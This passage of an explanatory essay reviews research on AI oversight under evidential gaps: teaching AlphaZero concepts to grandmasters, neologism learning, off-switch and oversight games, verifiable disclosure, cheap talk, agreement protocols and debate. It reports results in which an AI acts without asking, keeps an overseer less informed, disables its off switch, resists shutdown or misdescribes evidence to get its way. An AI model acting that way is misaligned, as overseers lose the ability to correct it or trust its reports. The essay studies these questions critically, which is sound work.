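They tested *teachability* on another network. For each vector they collected *prototypes*, other positions in which the same inequalities hold. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that could play chess but chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than a fifth of the concept's positions. They trained the student on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Students improved much more with the prototypes. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes improved the student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary self-play training would have. The teachability test eliminated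 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

To measure *novelty*, they tried to rebuild each remaining vector from activation patterns that occur in grandmasters' games, then from patterns that occur in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the closer match however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, leaving fewer than 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

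### Teaching it to four grandmasters

Each of the four grandmasters had held a world championship title of some kind. They first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. They received no verbal explanation, and nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

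In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes the opponent into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The purpose of the detour becomes clear only a few moves later, when AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, breaking one of the first rules beginners learn. The sacrifice works because the pawn's advance to h6 has left the enemy king exposed. Without that pawn move, AlphaZero would be losing. On this puzzle's concept, the grandmaster's score rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

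| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The last figure may be a misprint. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which is seven out of sixteen. Either way, all four players improved, and together they went from 13 puzzles solved to 24. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

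Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call this statistically significant. The standard error looks too small. If the 13 changes are independent measurements, the published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, which puts the gain less than three standard errors from zero rather than seven. The measurements aren't really independent either, since they come from only four people.

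The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have learned to look for strange moves without learning any particular concept. A player who has just seen a dozen solutions that defy normal principles will be readier to consider another. Schut and colleagues reply that players at this level look for unusual ideas all the time, which is plausible but untested. Their experiment with networks had the right comparison, because some student networks learned from random AlphaZero positions. A human version would give half the players prototypes of the concept and the other half equally surprising positions with nothing in common, then test everyone on the concept. Until someone does this, we can say only that a few hours with AlphaZero's solutions probably made these players better at finding its moves, and that learning specific concepts may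 be the reason. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

A puzzle counted as solved when the player chose AlphaZero's move. That is a reasonable standard in chess, because AlphaZero is much stronger than any human. But an overseer who learns from an agent's own examples, with the agent's answers marked as correct, could become better at predicting the agent without becoming better at catching its mistakes. The water operator would need examples with independent answers, which the old records provide because they show which nights ended in a burst.

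It is also unclear exactly what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind the queen sacrifice roughly as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term gain, often while improving the placement of one's own pieces. They add that this description may be incomplete and that it isn't obvious what the examples have in common. So a player might acquire the concept and still be unable to discuss it. An overseer in that position would have trouble explaining a decision to a colleague or handing over to the next shift.

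### Giving a machine's concept a name

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) take a different route in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* and propose inventing new words for machine concepts. They concede that a long description in existing words may be able to stand in for any missing term, but point out that it would be hard to talk about houses if we had to describe a house each time. A single word also combines with others, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse". A useful word has to be general enough to apply often and specific enough to be informative, so a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one particular table would apply too rarely to be useful.

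A new word can also keep people from assuming they already understand a concept. Researchers found a single unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim suggest that a new name would have reminded people that the model's version of sentiment probably differs from the human one. If the water agent had called its pattern a "slow leak", the operator might have thought they understood it and sent a crew to look for water on the road. But Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also say that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it.

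A follow-up study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), also tries to get the model to explain what a new word means. A language model represents each word it reads as a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. The researchers added one new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, and gave it the embedding of a neutral word such as "accurate" as a starting point. They then trained the model on 2,100 examples. In each one, a question ended with a request for the kind of answer named by the new word, and the response had the desired property, such as being one sentence long. Training changed only the new word's embedding.

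Next they asked the model what the new word meant, a method they call *self-verbalization*. No training example contained a definition, so it wasn't obvious that this would work. But for a word trained on deliberately incorrect answers, the model replied that such answers lack "complete, coherent, or meaningful" content and compared them to "a digital shrug".

A fluent definition might still be invented, so the researchers checked it by *plug-in evaluation*. They replaced the new word in the request with its definition and measured whether the model behaved in the same way. The score was the share of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples that the definition closed. For instance, Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the one-sentence training examples averaged 1.2, a gap of 41.7. A request that brought the average down to 15.8 would close 27.1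 sentences of that gap, or 65%.

Across seven properties, the new words closed 92% of the gap on average. Long definitions, which a stronger model summarised from Gemma's answers to twelve questions, closed 83%. The first single-word synonym that the model suggested closed only 25%, and the best closed 39%. Some results were well below these averages. For frequent use of the word "like", for example, the new word closed the whole gap but its long definition closed only 32%.

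The definition for incorrect answers closed 127% of the gap, so it made the model's answers even worse than the training examples. Its instructions included replying with a random word or string of characters. That produces bad answers, but a person who read the definition would not learn that the original examples were ordinary answers with mistakes. Plug-in evaluation shows that a description has the right effect on a score, but this does not establish that it has the right meaning.

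In what began as an informal experiment, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, and it offered "lack". A request for "a lack answer" means nothing to an English speaker, but it cut Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median answer from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. When asked to give a lack answer to a request for a tiramisu recipe, Gemma replied with little more than a list of ingredients and the word "repeat". The researchers call such words *machine-only synonyms*.

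These synonyms show the risk of trying to close a conceptual gap by having an agent define its terms. A definition can pass the plug-in test because it works on machines, yet convey nothing to a human reader or, worse, something false. "Lack" is harmless because it is obviously strange, but an operator would find it harder to notice a definition that reads well and means something else to the agent. The plug-in test therefore needs a human counterpart, in which people read the definition and then try to sort new cases with it.

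Nearly all the properties in this study were also human ones, such as flattery, brevity and refusal. The researchers knew what each word ought to mean, so they could judge the definitions, but this didn't test the method on a concept that people lack. The closest they came was a word for answers to which a stronger model would assign a higher probability, a property people have no everyday notion of. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when asked with the new word, and 28% of the time when given five examples instead. The word therefore conveyed something to Gemma, but the researchers didn't test whether it conveyed anything to people.

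New words may not be needed for familiar concepts. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) repeated the method on another model, Mistral 7B, with one word for short answers and another for answers suited to young schoolchildren. For short answers, plain English instructions closed 94.8% of the gap and the new word closed 95.5%. For children's answers, the instructions closed 85.7% and the new word 69.2%. When asked to describe its children's answers, the model sometimes made up further words, including "poornessily", which it explained as making things simple for everyone. The researchers suspect that these were failed attempts to produce the new word, which had never appeared in a reply during training.

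### Are some concepts beyond people?

Both lines of research assume that people can learn what a machine has learned, given the right examples or words. Yampolskiy denies this. He argues that for some decisions, no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation, because people are "simply not smart enough to understand certain concepts". He calls this *incomprehensibility*, and it is separate from his claim that some decisions have no explanation that is both accurate and comprehensible. He offers several arguments for incomprehensibility but no experiment.

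Yampolskiy's most intuitive argument compares a superintelligent system explaining itself to people with an adult explaining something to a child. When a five-year-old asks where babies come from, adults talk about a seed and an egg, because the child wouldn't understand an explanation of DNA. The gap in intelligence between a superintelligent system and adults might be much larger than the gap between adults and children, and the system would have to simplify at least as drastically. Yampolskiy suggests that no one could understand concepts that require an IQ above about 250, because nobody has ever scored that high.

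The analogy has some force, since most people can think of a subject they failed to learn despite good teaching. But most five-year-olds can understand DNA ten years later. By then they have both grown up and had ten years of lessons, and the analogy doesn't show which made the difference. This matters because adults facing a superintelligence won't grow up again. The IQ figure of 250 is also hard to interpret, because IQ compares people with one another rather than measuring the difficulty of concepts, and nobody has shown that understanding a concept can require a minimum IQ.

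Yampolskiy also appeals to the theory of computation, which proves that simple machines cannot do some things that more complex ones can. For example, a machine with a fixed amount of memory cannot check whether the brackets match in formulas of every length, because some formula will have more open brackets than the machine can track. People can hold about seven items in mind, while a computer can hold a trillion in memory, so people might be the simpler machine.

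But people can use pencil and paper to work with more than they can hold in mind. Anyone with enough patience can check the brackets in a formula of any length this way. Yampolskiy accepts that, given unlimited time, people and advanced machines might belong to the same class, and says only that people would fail in practice. His argument is therefore about the time and effort a task takes. Teaching a concept can reduce both, because it turns many items into one: someone who has learned the flow pattern no longer has to hold forty readings in mind.

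His last argument uses Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, according to which any consistent formal system that can express basic arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. If decisions are like mathematical statements and explanations are like proofs, then some decisions have no explanation. Even if one accepts the comparison, it does not show a gap between people and machines. If a statement has no proof in the system an agent uses, the agent has no proof to share, so it and its overseer both lack an explanation for any decision that rests on that statement.

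The teaching results don't refute Yampolskiy, however, because he claims only that *some* concepts are unteachable. Schut and colleagues tested 13 concepts, chosen from the fewer than 2% of candidates that survived their filters, and one filter removed concepts that another network couldn't learn easily. They also taught only players at the frontier of human chess, because they wanted the new concepts to be just beyond what the learner could manage alone and thought weaker players would be too far behind. Even so, scores on five of the 13 concepts didn't improve.

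Those five don't support Yampolskiy either. With four puzzles before and four after, a score can easily stay level or fall by chance, and the players had limited time. Any failure to learn may also be the fault of the teaching. Schut and colleagues suggest giving players unlimited time and letting them try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it responds. Nobody has tested whether there are concepts that networks learn quickly from a few dozen examples but that strong players make no progress on after months of such practice. Finding some would be real evidence for Yampolskiy's view.

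Yampolskiy gives reasons to expect a limit but doesn't show where it lies, and the chess study makes it likely that people can learn at least some of what lies beyond current human knowledge. A particular overseer will reach a practical limit much sooner. A concept that a world champion can learn in an afternoon may take an ordinary club player years, and the water operator who gets a query at three in the morning has only minutes. The agent can't teach the flow pattern in that time, so it would have to teach it from the old records, weeks before it needs a decision.

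## Evidence the overseer cannot inspect, and when an agent should still defer

On the ammonia night, the operator knows what a tenfold rise in ammonia would mean but can't see the probe's readings. An operator who doubts the agent may refuse to close the intake when the town needs it closed. An agent that can foresee this refusal and cares only about the town's water might do better to close the intake without asking. Researchers have built several mathematical models of when an agent in this position should still defer.

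### The off-switch game

The models build on one from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much the action is worth to a human. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, who knows the action's value and allows it unless that value is negative. Waiting therefore keeps the good actions and blocks only the bad ones. *The Off-Switch Game* proves that waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

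Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant called Rob could book Alice an expensive hotel. As far as Rob knows, the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice says yes 60% of the time, and in those cases the booking is worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

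All this assumes that Alice's answer is right. Suppose Rob is more confident and puts the value between −10 and 90. Booking at once is then worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so asking is only slightly better. Neth points out that Rob might mishear the answer. If Rob gets the wrong answer with probability ε, asking is worth

$$0.9 \times 45 \times (1-\varepsilon) + 0.1 \times (-5) \times \varepsilon = 40.5 - 41\varepsilon$$

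which falls below 40 once ε is more than about 1.2%. An overseer who lacks some of the agent's evidence will also give wrong answers, and the effect on the agent's calculation is much the same.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider humans who choose badly. Their extreme case is a toddler alone in a self-driving car, who should not have access to an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any pattern of human irrationality. But the water operator is rational, and might weigh everything they know perfectly and still refuse because they can't see the probe.

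### The File Deletion Game

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the human rational but lets the human and the AI each observe only part of the state of the world, which chance picks at the start. The AI then acts, waits or switches itself off. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the AI off. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead.

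In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. The human's operating system is version 1.0 or version 2.0, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The AI assistant has some code for the job. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code merely fails on the newer one. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following:

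| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. A human with version 1.0 expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from running the code and refuses. A human with version 2.0 expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 and approves. The two versions are equally likely, so the average payoff is 1.

When the code is modern, both of these answers are right. When it is legacy code, both are wrong, because the human turns down the +3 and accepts the −1. The assistant does better to run legacy code without asking, which gets both payoffs, and to ask only about modern code. The average is then

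$$\frac{3 - 1 + 0 + 5}{4} = \frac{7}{4}$$

No other pair of policies does as well. So an assistant that shares the human's goals exactly should sometimes bypass a perfectly rational human, because the human can't see which kind of code is involved.

Garber and colleagues also prove a rule for cases where one side knows more. One side's observations are *redundant* if they give no information about the state beyond what the other side has observed. If the AI's observations are redundant, it can always defer without losing anything. If the human's are redundant, the AI never needs to defer. Deferring always works in the original off-switch game because the AI's observations there are redundant.

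### More information can mean less deference

It would be natural to expect the AI to defer more as the human learns more. Better information on either side never lowers the best achievable payoff, but Garber and colleagues show that it can make the AI defer less. In a second version of the file game there are three equally likely operating systems and two equally likely kinds of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
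|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always ask. The human approves version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average payoff of 1. If the human sees the whole number, they also approve version 1.1, where the code is worth 0.5 on average. Approving version 1.1 yields a gain if the assistant has code B but a loss of 2 if it has code A. Asking about code A therefore no longer prevents that loss and only blocks the gain of 1 on version 1.0, so the assistant should run code A without asking. It then asks only about code B, and the average payoff rises to 4/3.

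Making the AI less informed can also backfire by making it defer less. Suppose an assistant offers to fix a programmer's bugs, which is always worthwhile when there are many bugs but can do harm when there are fewer and the programmer is an expert. If the assistant can tell which case it is in, it should ask first when there are fewer bugs. If it can't tell, it should always fix the bugs without asking, because the gains when there are many outweigh the occasional harm when there are fewer.

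The more obvious remedy is to let the AI tell the human what it has seen. In the first file game, one word is enough. If the assistant always asks and says whether the code is legacy or modern, the human approves exactly the two good combinations, and the average payoff is (3 + 5)/4 = 2, which is higher than 7/4. The human can't check the word (economists call such a message cheap talk), but has no reason to doubt an assistant with the same goals. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI can communicate its whole observation, then in at least one optimal policy the AI always defers.

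A slightly wider channel may have the opposite effect. Garber and colleagues describe games in which the AI can send one message fewer than it would need to report everything. It uses its messages for the situations where the human's knowledge matters most and handles the rest without asking. With no messages, it would have asked every time. The researchers say that one extra message can cut deference from always to almost never. (Their published payoffs leave the two policies tied, but making two of the losses slightly smaller breaks the tie.) How often an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well its overseer is informed.

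### A robot that doesn't ask

When the assistant in the first file game follows its best policy, a human who knows that policy can infer that the code is modern just from being asked. The human would have given the same answers without this hint. In the model from *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), however, whether an accident happens depends on such a hint.

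Tong takes the rules from *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025). The agent either acts or asks, and the human either trusts it or oversees it. The human can change the outcome only if the agent asks. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot is about to grab an item at high speed from a top shelf. Its cameras and force sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed. The operator on the floor can't read the sensors but knows how good or bad each possible result would be. The robot isn't sure of the operator's priorities.

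| Result | Value to operator | Chance if bracket is damaged | Chance if bracket is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples into the aisle | −1,000 | 70% | 0% |
| Item dropped | −700 | 20% | 0% |
| Normal pick | 0 | 10% | 5% |
| Faster pick, slightly misaligned | +200 | 0% | 15% |
| Pick 30% faster | +500 | 0% | 80% |

The grasp is worth −840 on average with a damaged bracket and +430 with a sound one. Before hearing from the robot, the operator puts the chance of a hazard at 0.30, so their own estimate is

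$$0.70 \times 430 + 0.30 \times (-840) = +49$$

Suppose the robot asks and the operator doesn't treat the question as evidence of a hazard. The operator's estimate is still +49, so they let the grasp go ahead. They would step in only if they put the chance of a hazard above 430/1,270, or about 34%. The interruption also subtracts 100 from the payoff. The robot can predict all this, so it doesn't ask, and the stack probably falls.

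### The question as a warning

Now suppose the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, and the operator knows this. The question raises the operator's probability of a hazard from 30% to 100%. The grasp is then worth −840 to them, so they stop it.

The robot still has to decide whether the interruption is worthwhile, because some operators might not mind the spill. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that this operator minds, asking avoids an average loss of 0.5 × 840 = 420, which is more than the 100 lost by interrupting. Asking is worthwhile if the chance that the operator minds is above 100/840, or about 12%.

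The operator's initial 30% does not affect this second threshold. With the convention, the operator responds as firmly to a rare hazard as to a common one. Otherwise, an operator who has seen few hazards is even less likely to step in, which leaves a safer robot in a worse position when something does go wrong.

The warning only works if the robot doesn't ask too often. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 grasps are hazardous, and the robot asks about all of those and some of the safe ones. With Tong's payoffs, the operator should stop the grasps it asks about if more than 34% of the questions concern hazards. The robot can then ask about at most roughly 195 of the 9,900 safe grasps, or 2%. Beyond that, the operator is right to approve every grasp. Coding agents that ask permission for routine commands are probably well past this limit, which may help explain why users approve nearly all of their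 requests.

With the same figures, the operator should stop the grasp even if the robot's sensors raise some false alarms, as long as more than about a third of the alarms are real. Relying on the robot's judgement is a reasonable way to prevent an accident, but it doesn't narrow the evidential gap. The operator still can't see the bracket, so they can't tell when the robot is mistaken.

In Tong's model the robot can only act or ask, because a separate fixed policy chooses the proposals. If the robot could withdraw the grasp itself, it would save the same 420 on average without losing 100 to the interruption. Withdrawing would lose something only with operators who don't mind the spill, and it would still be better than asking unless the grasp was worth more than 200 to them even with a damaged bracket. The case for asking is stronger when the agent is unsure what the human wants than when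 it only knows of a danger.

Some evidence suggests that two learners can arrive at a convention like this by themselves. Overman and Bayati built 144 simulated tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. They trained two copies of a language model, one as the agent and one as the human, on 114 of these tasks and kept the other 30 for testing. Some steps were risky because the instructions were incomplete. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the simulated human chose to oversee at 99.8% and 2.7%, respectively. However, both models read a description of the situation, so the agent had no private evidence. The simulation also made a step safe whenever one model asked and the other oversaw, so the overseer never had to judge anything. Whether people would learn the same convention is untested.

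### Repeated rounds

If the robot keeps working and nobody repairs the bracket, the operator can learn from what happens. In the warehouse example, one bad grasp is always enough to raise the operator's probability that the bracket is damaged past 34%, so they will step in the next time the robot asks. A toppled stack or a dropped item never happens with a sound bracket, so either one reveals the damage. Even a normal pick is twice as likely with a damaged bracket, which raises the probability from 30% to 46%. But learning this way causes an average loss of 840.

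The operator takes longer to learn when the results are less informative. Tong shows that the expected number of rounds is then roughly *L*/η, where *L* is the distance in log-odds between the operator's current belief and the threshold, and η is the average evidence per round (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the results of hazardous and safe actions). Going from 30% to 34% is a distance of about 0.18. If each round supplied 0.02, the operator would need about nine bad rounds to be ready to step in.

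The robot can speed this up by asking. Tong considers an operator who lets the first grasp through, then realises that the robot asks only about hazards and steps in from the second round on. In this case, asking is better than never asking if the chance that the operator minds is above 12% divided by γ, the weight that the team gives to the next round relative to the current one. With γ = 0.9, the threshold is about 13%.

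Tong doesn't compare asking from the start with staying silent until the operator has learned from the results. In the warehouse example, staying silent is better by 100, since the operator learns as quickly from the first accident as from the question. Asking early makes more sense when damage builds up unseen. An operator who understands the first question immediately also avoids the first accident, so it would be better to explain the convention before the robot starts work.

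### What the models assume

Garber and colleagues assume that the human draws conclusions from the fact that the AI asked, but they also study a human who ignores this and decides only on what they see. Giving such a human more information can lower the payoff. In one example, the AI's average payoff is 1/2 with a human who cannot tell two situations apart, and 1/3 with one who can. The less informed human approves the action in both situations, and the AI prevents the one bad outcome by switching itself off. The better informed human refuses in the second situation, because the action is slightly bad there on average, and so blocks a good action that the AI would have let through. An AI that shares the human's goals could therefore have a reason to keep the human less informed.

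This matters because the more sophisticated human may be hard to find. Garber and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large game. The testers who missed dangerous commands in Anthropic's study weren't reading the prompts carefully, let alone working out why the agent had asked.

Both sides must also know all the possible states and how likely each one is. The warehouse operator meets this condition quite easily, because they only need a probability for "hazardous" and don't have to know what a shelf bracket is. But someone who has never considered that a grasp might be hazardous doesn't have the 30% estimate to revise.

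Neth notes that the argument for deferring also depends on the AI valuing information, which some reasonable designs don't always do. An AI that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information because it could be misleading. An AI that isn't certain it will update its beliefs correctly may also avoid information, and Neth thinks any advanced system should have some doubt about its own updating.

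The file game lasts one round, and Garber and colleagues assume that the AI loses nothing by asking. With more rounds, the AI might have other ways to learn what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot could then gain by disabling its off switch, getting the information it needs in another way, and deciding for itself.

### If the agent's goals are wrong

The most important assumption is that the human and the AI want the same thing. "Optimal" in these models means best by the payoffs in the table, and the AI acts on those payoffs whether or not they are right. Garber and colleagues note that a payoff function may leave out part of what the human cares about, so avoiding shutdown to maximise it may be bad.

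Suppose the assistant in the first file game has one number wrong. Legacy code on version 2.0 doesn't fail harmlessly but corrupts the files, so its true value is −10 rather than −1. The human knows this and the assistant doesn't. The average payoffs, by the true values, are then:

| Assistant's policy | Assistant's payoffs are right | Legacy code on version 2.0 is really worth −10 |
|---|---|---|
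| Run legacy code, ask about modern code | 1.75 | −0.5 |
| Always ask, without naming the code | 1 | 0 |
| Always ask, and name the code | 2 | 2 |

The first policy is better than silent asking if the assistant's payoffs are right, and worse if they are wrong. Requiring the assistant always to ask works like insurance, since it loses 0.75 per task in the first case and gains 0.5 in the second. The designer would have to judge how likely the second case is. The assistant can't judge this well, because by its own figures there is nothing to insure against. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly warn that an agent too confident in its estimates of value will be hard to correct.

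Overman and Bayati bound the harm to the human when the agent's goals and the human's are nearly the same. Suppose each one's reward at every step is within κ of some common reward. If the agent gains by acting instead of asking in a given situation, the human loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is again the weight on the next step. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 400κ, so a difference too small to notice at any one step can still allow a considerable loss over many steps.

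When the assistant names the code, the human gets 2 in both columns, because they have the evidence they need and apply their own values to it. So the best reason to give an overseer the agent's evidence is that deferring then protects the overseer if the agent's goals are wrong, without making the outcome worse if they are right.

This works only if the assistant describes the code truthfully. The assistant with one wrong number has no reason to lie, since it doesn't want legacy code to run on version 2.0 either. An agent whose goals differ more might describe the code in whatever way gets the answer it wants. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent their shutdown button from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed, even when they lose something by doing so. A human overseeing an agent like that would need to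 see the code.

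## Ways to share or check evidence the agent holds

An agent can close an evidential gap most directly by showing the overseer the evidence in a form the overseer can check. Economists call this *verifiable disclosure*. The agent can withhold such evidence but cannot fake it.

### Reading silence as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that, under certain conditions, a party that can prove what it knows will reveal nearly all of it, including the parts it would rather hide.

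If the ammonia probe signs its readings digitally, the operator can tell a genuine one from a fake. In this example, the reading is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and the higher the operator thinks it is, the more willing they are to close the intake. The agent wants the intake closed whatever the reading. If it never showed a reading, the operator would assume the average, 3, so an agent with a 4 or a 5 does better to show it. Silence then means a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so an agent with a 3 should show it too. Silence now means a 1 or a 2, so an agent with a 2 should also show it. That leaves only the 1, which the operator can infer from the agent's silence.

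Economists call this process *unravelling*. It doesn't require the agent to be honest or to want what the operator wants. But the operator must know which answer the agent is hoping for, and must also know that it has a reading. If the probe fails half the time, an agent with a low reading can pretend to have none. It will then show a 3, 4 or 5 and hide a 1 or 2. An operator who hears nothing expects a reading of

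$$\frac{0.5 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2}{0.7} \approx 2.6$$

which suits the agent better than admitting to a 2.

Most AI agents are closer to this second case. An agent may have opened hundreds of files, and its overseer rarely knows what it found in them. If a separate program logged every file the agent opened, the overseer could ask about a particular file and treat a refusal to answer as bad news, which would restore some of the pressure to disclose. But the overseer would also have to be suspicious enough to draw that conclusion, and people who approve nearly every prompt probably aren't.

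### When the overseer can only listen

Without the signature, the agent's report is what game theorists call cheap talk. One word was enough in the file game because the assistant and the human wanted the same thing. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out what happens when the two sides want slightly different things.

Suppose the operator can close the intake by any fraction from 0 to 1. The best fraction for the town is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and only the agent knows it. The agent is slightly overcautious and always wants the intake closed by 0.1 more than is best. If the operator believed its exact figures, the agent would add 0.1 to each. An operator who expected this would subtract 0.1, so the agent would add 0.2, and so on. Exact reports therefore cannot remain credible.

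A cruder language can. The agent says "low" when the best fraction is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The operator responds with the average of each range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". When the best fraction is exactly 0.3, the agent wants 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. Below that point it prefers the response to "low", and above it the response to "high", so it has no reason to lie. With a bias of *b*, the largest number of distinct messages that can work is the largest *N* for which

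$$2N(N-1)\,b < 1$$

A bias of 0.01 allows seven messages, 0.1 allows two, and 0.25 or more allows only one, so the operator learns nothing from the report. Even if an agent with a bias of 0.1 reports a figure to four decimal places, the operator can learn only whether the value is low or high.

A message is more credible if the sender would lose something by lying. Rauba and colleagues give the example of a used-car seller who reassures buyers by offering a warranty. The warranty works because it would cost more to offer on a bad car. An AI agent usually loses nothing when its report turns out to be false, so any warranty would have to come from the company that built or runs it.

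### Exchanging opinions instead of evidence

The evidence may be too bulky to hand over, so the agent and its overseer might prefer to exchange only their conclusions. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that this can work for two honest, rational people with a *common prior*, meaning they would assign the same probabilities to everything if neither had seen any evidence. If each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, their opinions must be equal.

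In 1982, John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis described how two people could get to that point by taking turns announcing their current estimates. For example, suppose there has been a spill at one of nine factories upstream, each equally likely to be the source. Only factories 3 and 4 handle ammonia. The agent's sensors show whether the spill came from factories 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, and the operator's phone calls show whether it came from 1–4, 5–8 or 9. The actual source is factory 1.

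1. The agent knows that the source is 1, 2 or 3, and puts the chance of ammonia at 1/3.
2. The operator knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and says 1/2.
3. The agent again says 1/3. If its sensors had pointed to 4–6, it would now know that the source was factory 4, because that is the only factory in both groups, and would have said 1.
4. The operator rules out factory 4 and says 1/3.

They now agree, although neither has described a sensor or a phone call.

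Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), asked how long such conversations take. He had suspected that they might be absurdly long, but found that the number of messages needed to agree within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, is at most proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\delta\,\varepsilon^{2}}$$

For agreement within 0.1 with 90% probability, the limit on communication is 1,000 times some constant. It doesn't depend on how much either side knows, and two-bit messages are enough. Working out what to say is much harder. The computing time for Aaronson's procedure for realistic agents also doesn't depend on how much they know, but it grows so fast as the allowed disagreement shrinks that he calls the procedure impractical.

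Aaronson also points out that this hardly resembles human conversation. If Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5% and Alice replies with 90%, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. Few people change their minds so readily, and an overseer who did would be dangerously easy to mislead. If the agent in the factory example had lied at step 3 and said 1, the operator would have concluded that the spill came from factory 4, and nothing in the conversation would have exposed the lie.

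Two parties can also agree honestly without pooling what they know. In the first file game, the assistant knows only the code and the human knows only the version, so both put the chance that the two match at 50%. They agree immediately and could repeat "50%" forever, although the code and the version together would give them the answer. The open questions in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) include when an agreed estimate is approximately correct.

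The assumption of a common prior is doubtful for a person and a machine. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, drops it. For one person, one AI and one task, he shows that the number of messages needed is at most proportional to

$$D + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^{2}\delta^{2}}$$

where *D* is the number of states the task could be in. Thirty yes-or-no facts already give about a billion states, so the limit is no longer reassuring. For agents with limited computing power that must pass for perfect reasoners, Nayebi calculates a cost of more than 10 to the power of 26 billion basic steps, even with a common prior and very loose standards of agreement. That figure is for a task with a single possible state, where there is nothing to disagree about, so it mostly shows that the bound is loose.

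Nayebi suggests that models trained largely on human writing may start with priors close to ours. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) offers procedures that run in a reasonable time and make no assumptions about how the evidence is distributed, so computation time may not be the main obstacle. But each of Nayebi's agents still needs to know what the others could have observed, and he represents hidden intentions as a limited amount of random noise in the messages, which is much easier to handle than a deliberate lie.

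### Two AIs and a text the judge cannot see

In another approach, called *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in the hope that each will expose the other's false claims. Several experiments have tested debate by creating an evidential gap.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. Two copies of a language model read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds, with up to 150 words per turn. The judge never saw the story, but the debaters could quote from it, and a tool marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, one model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the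 time, while the judge asked it questions.

| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate | Judge reads the story |
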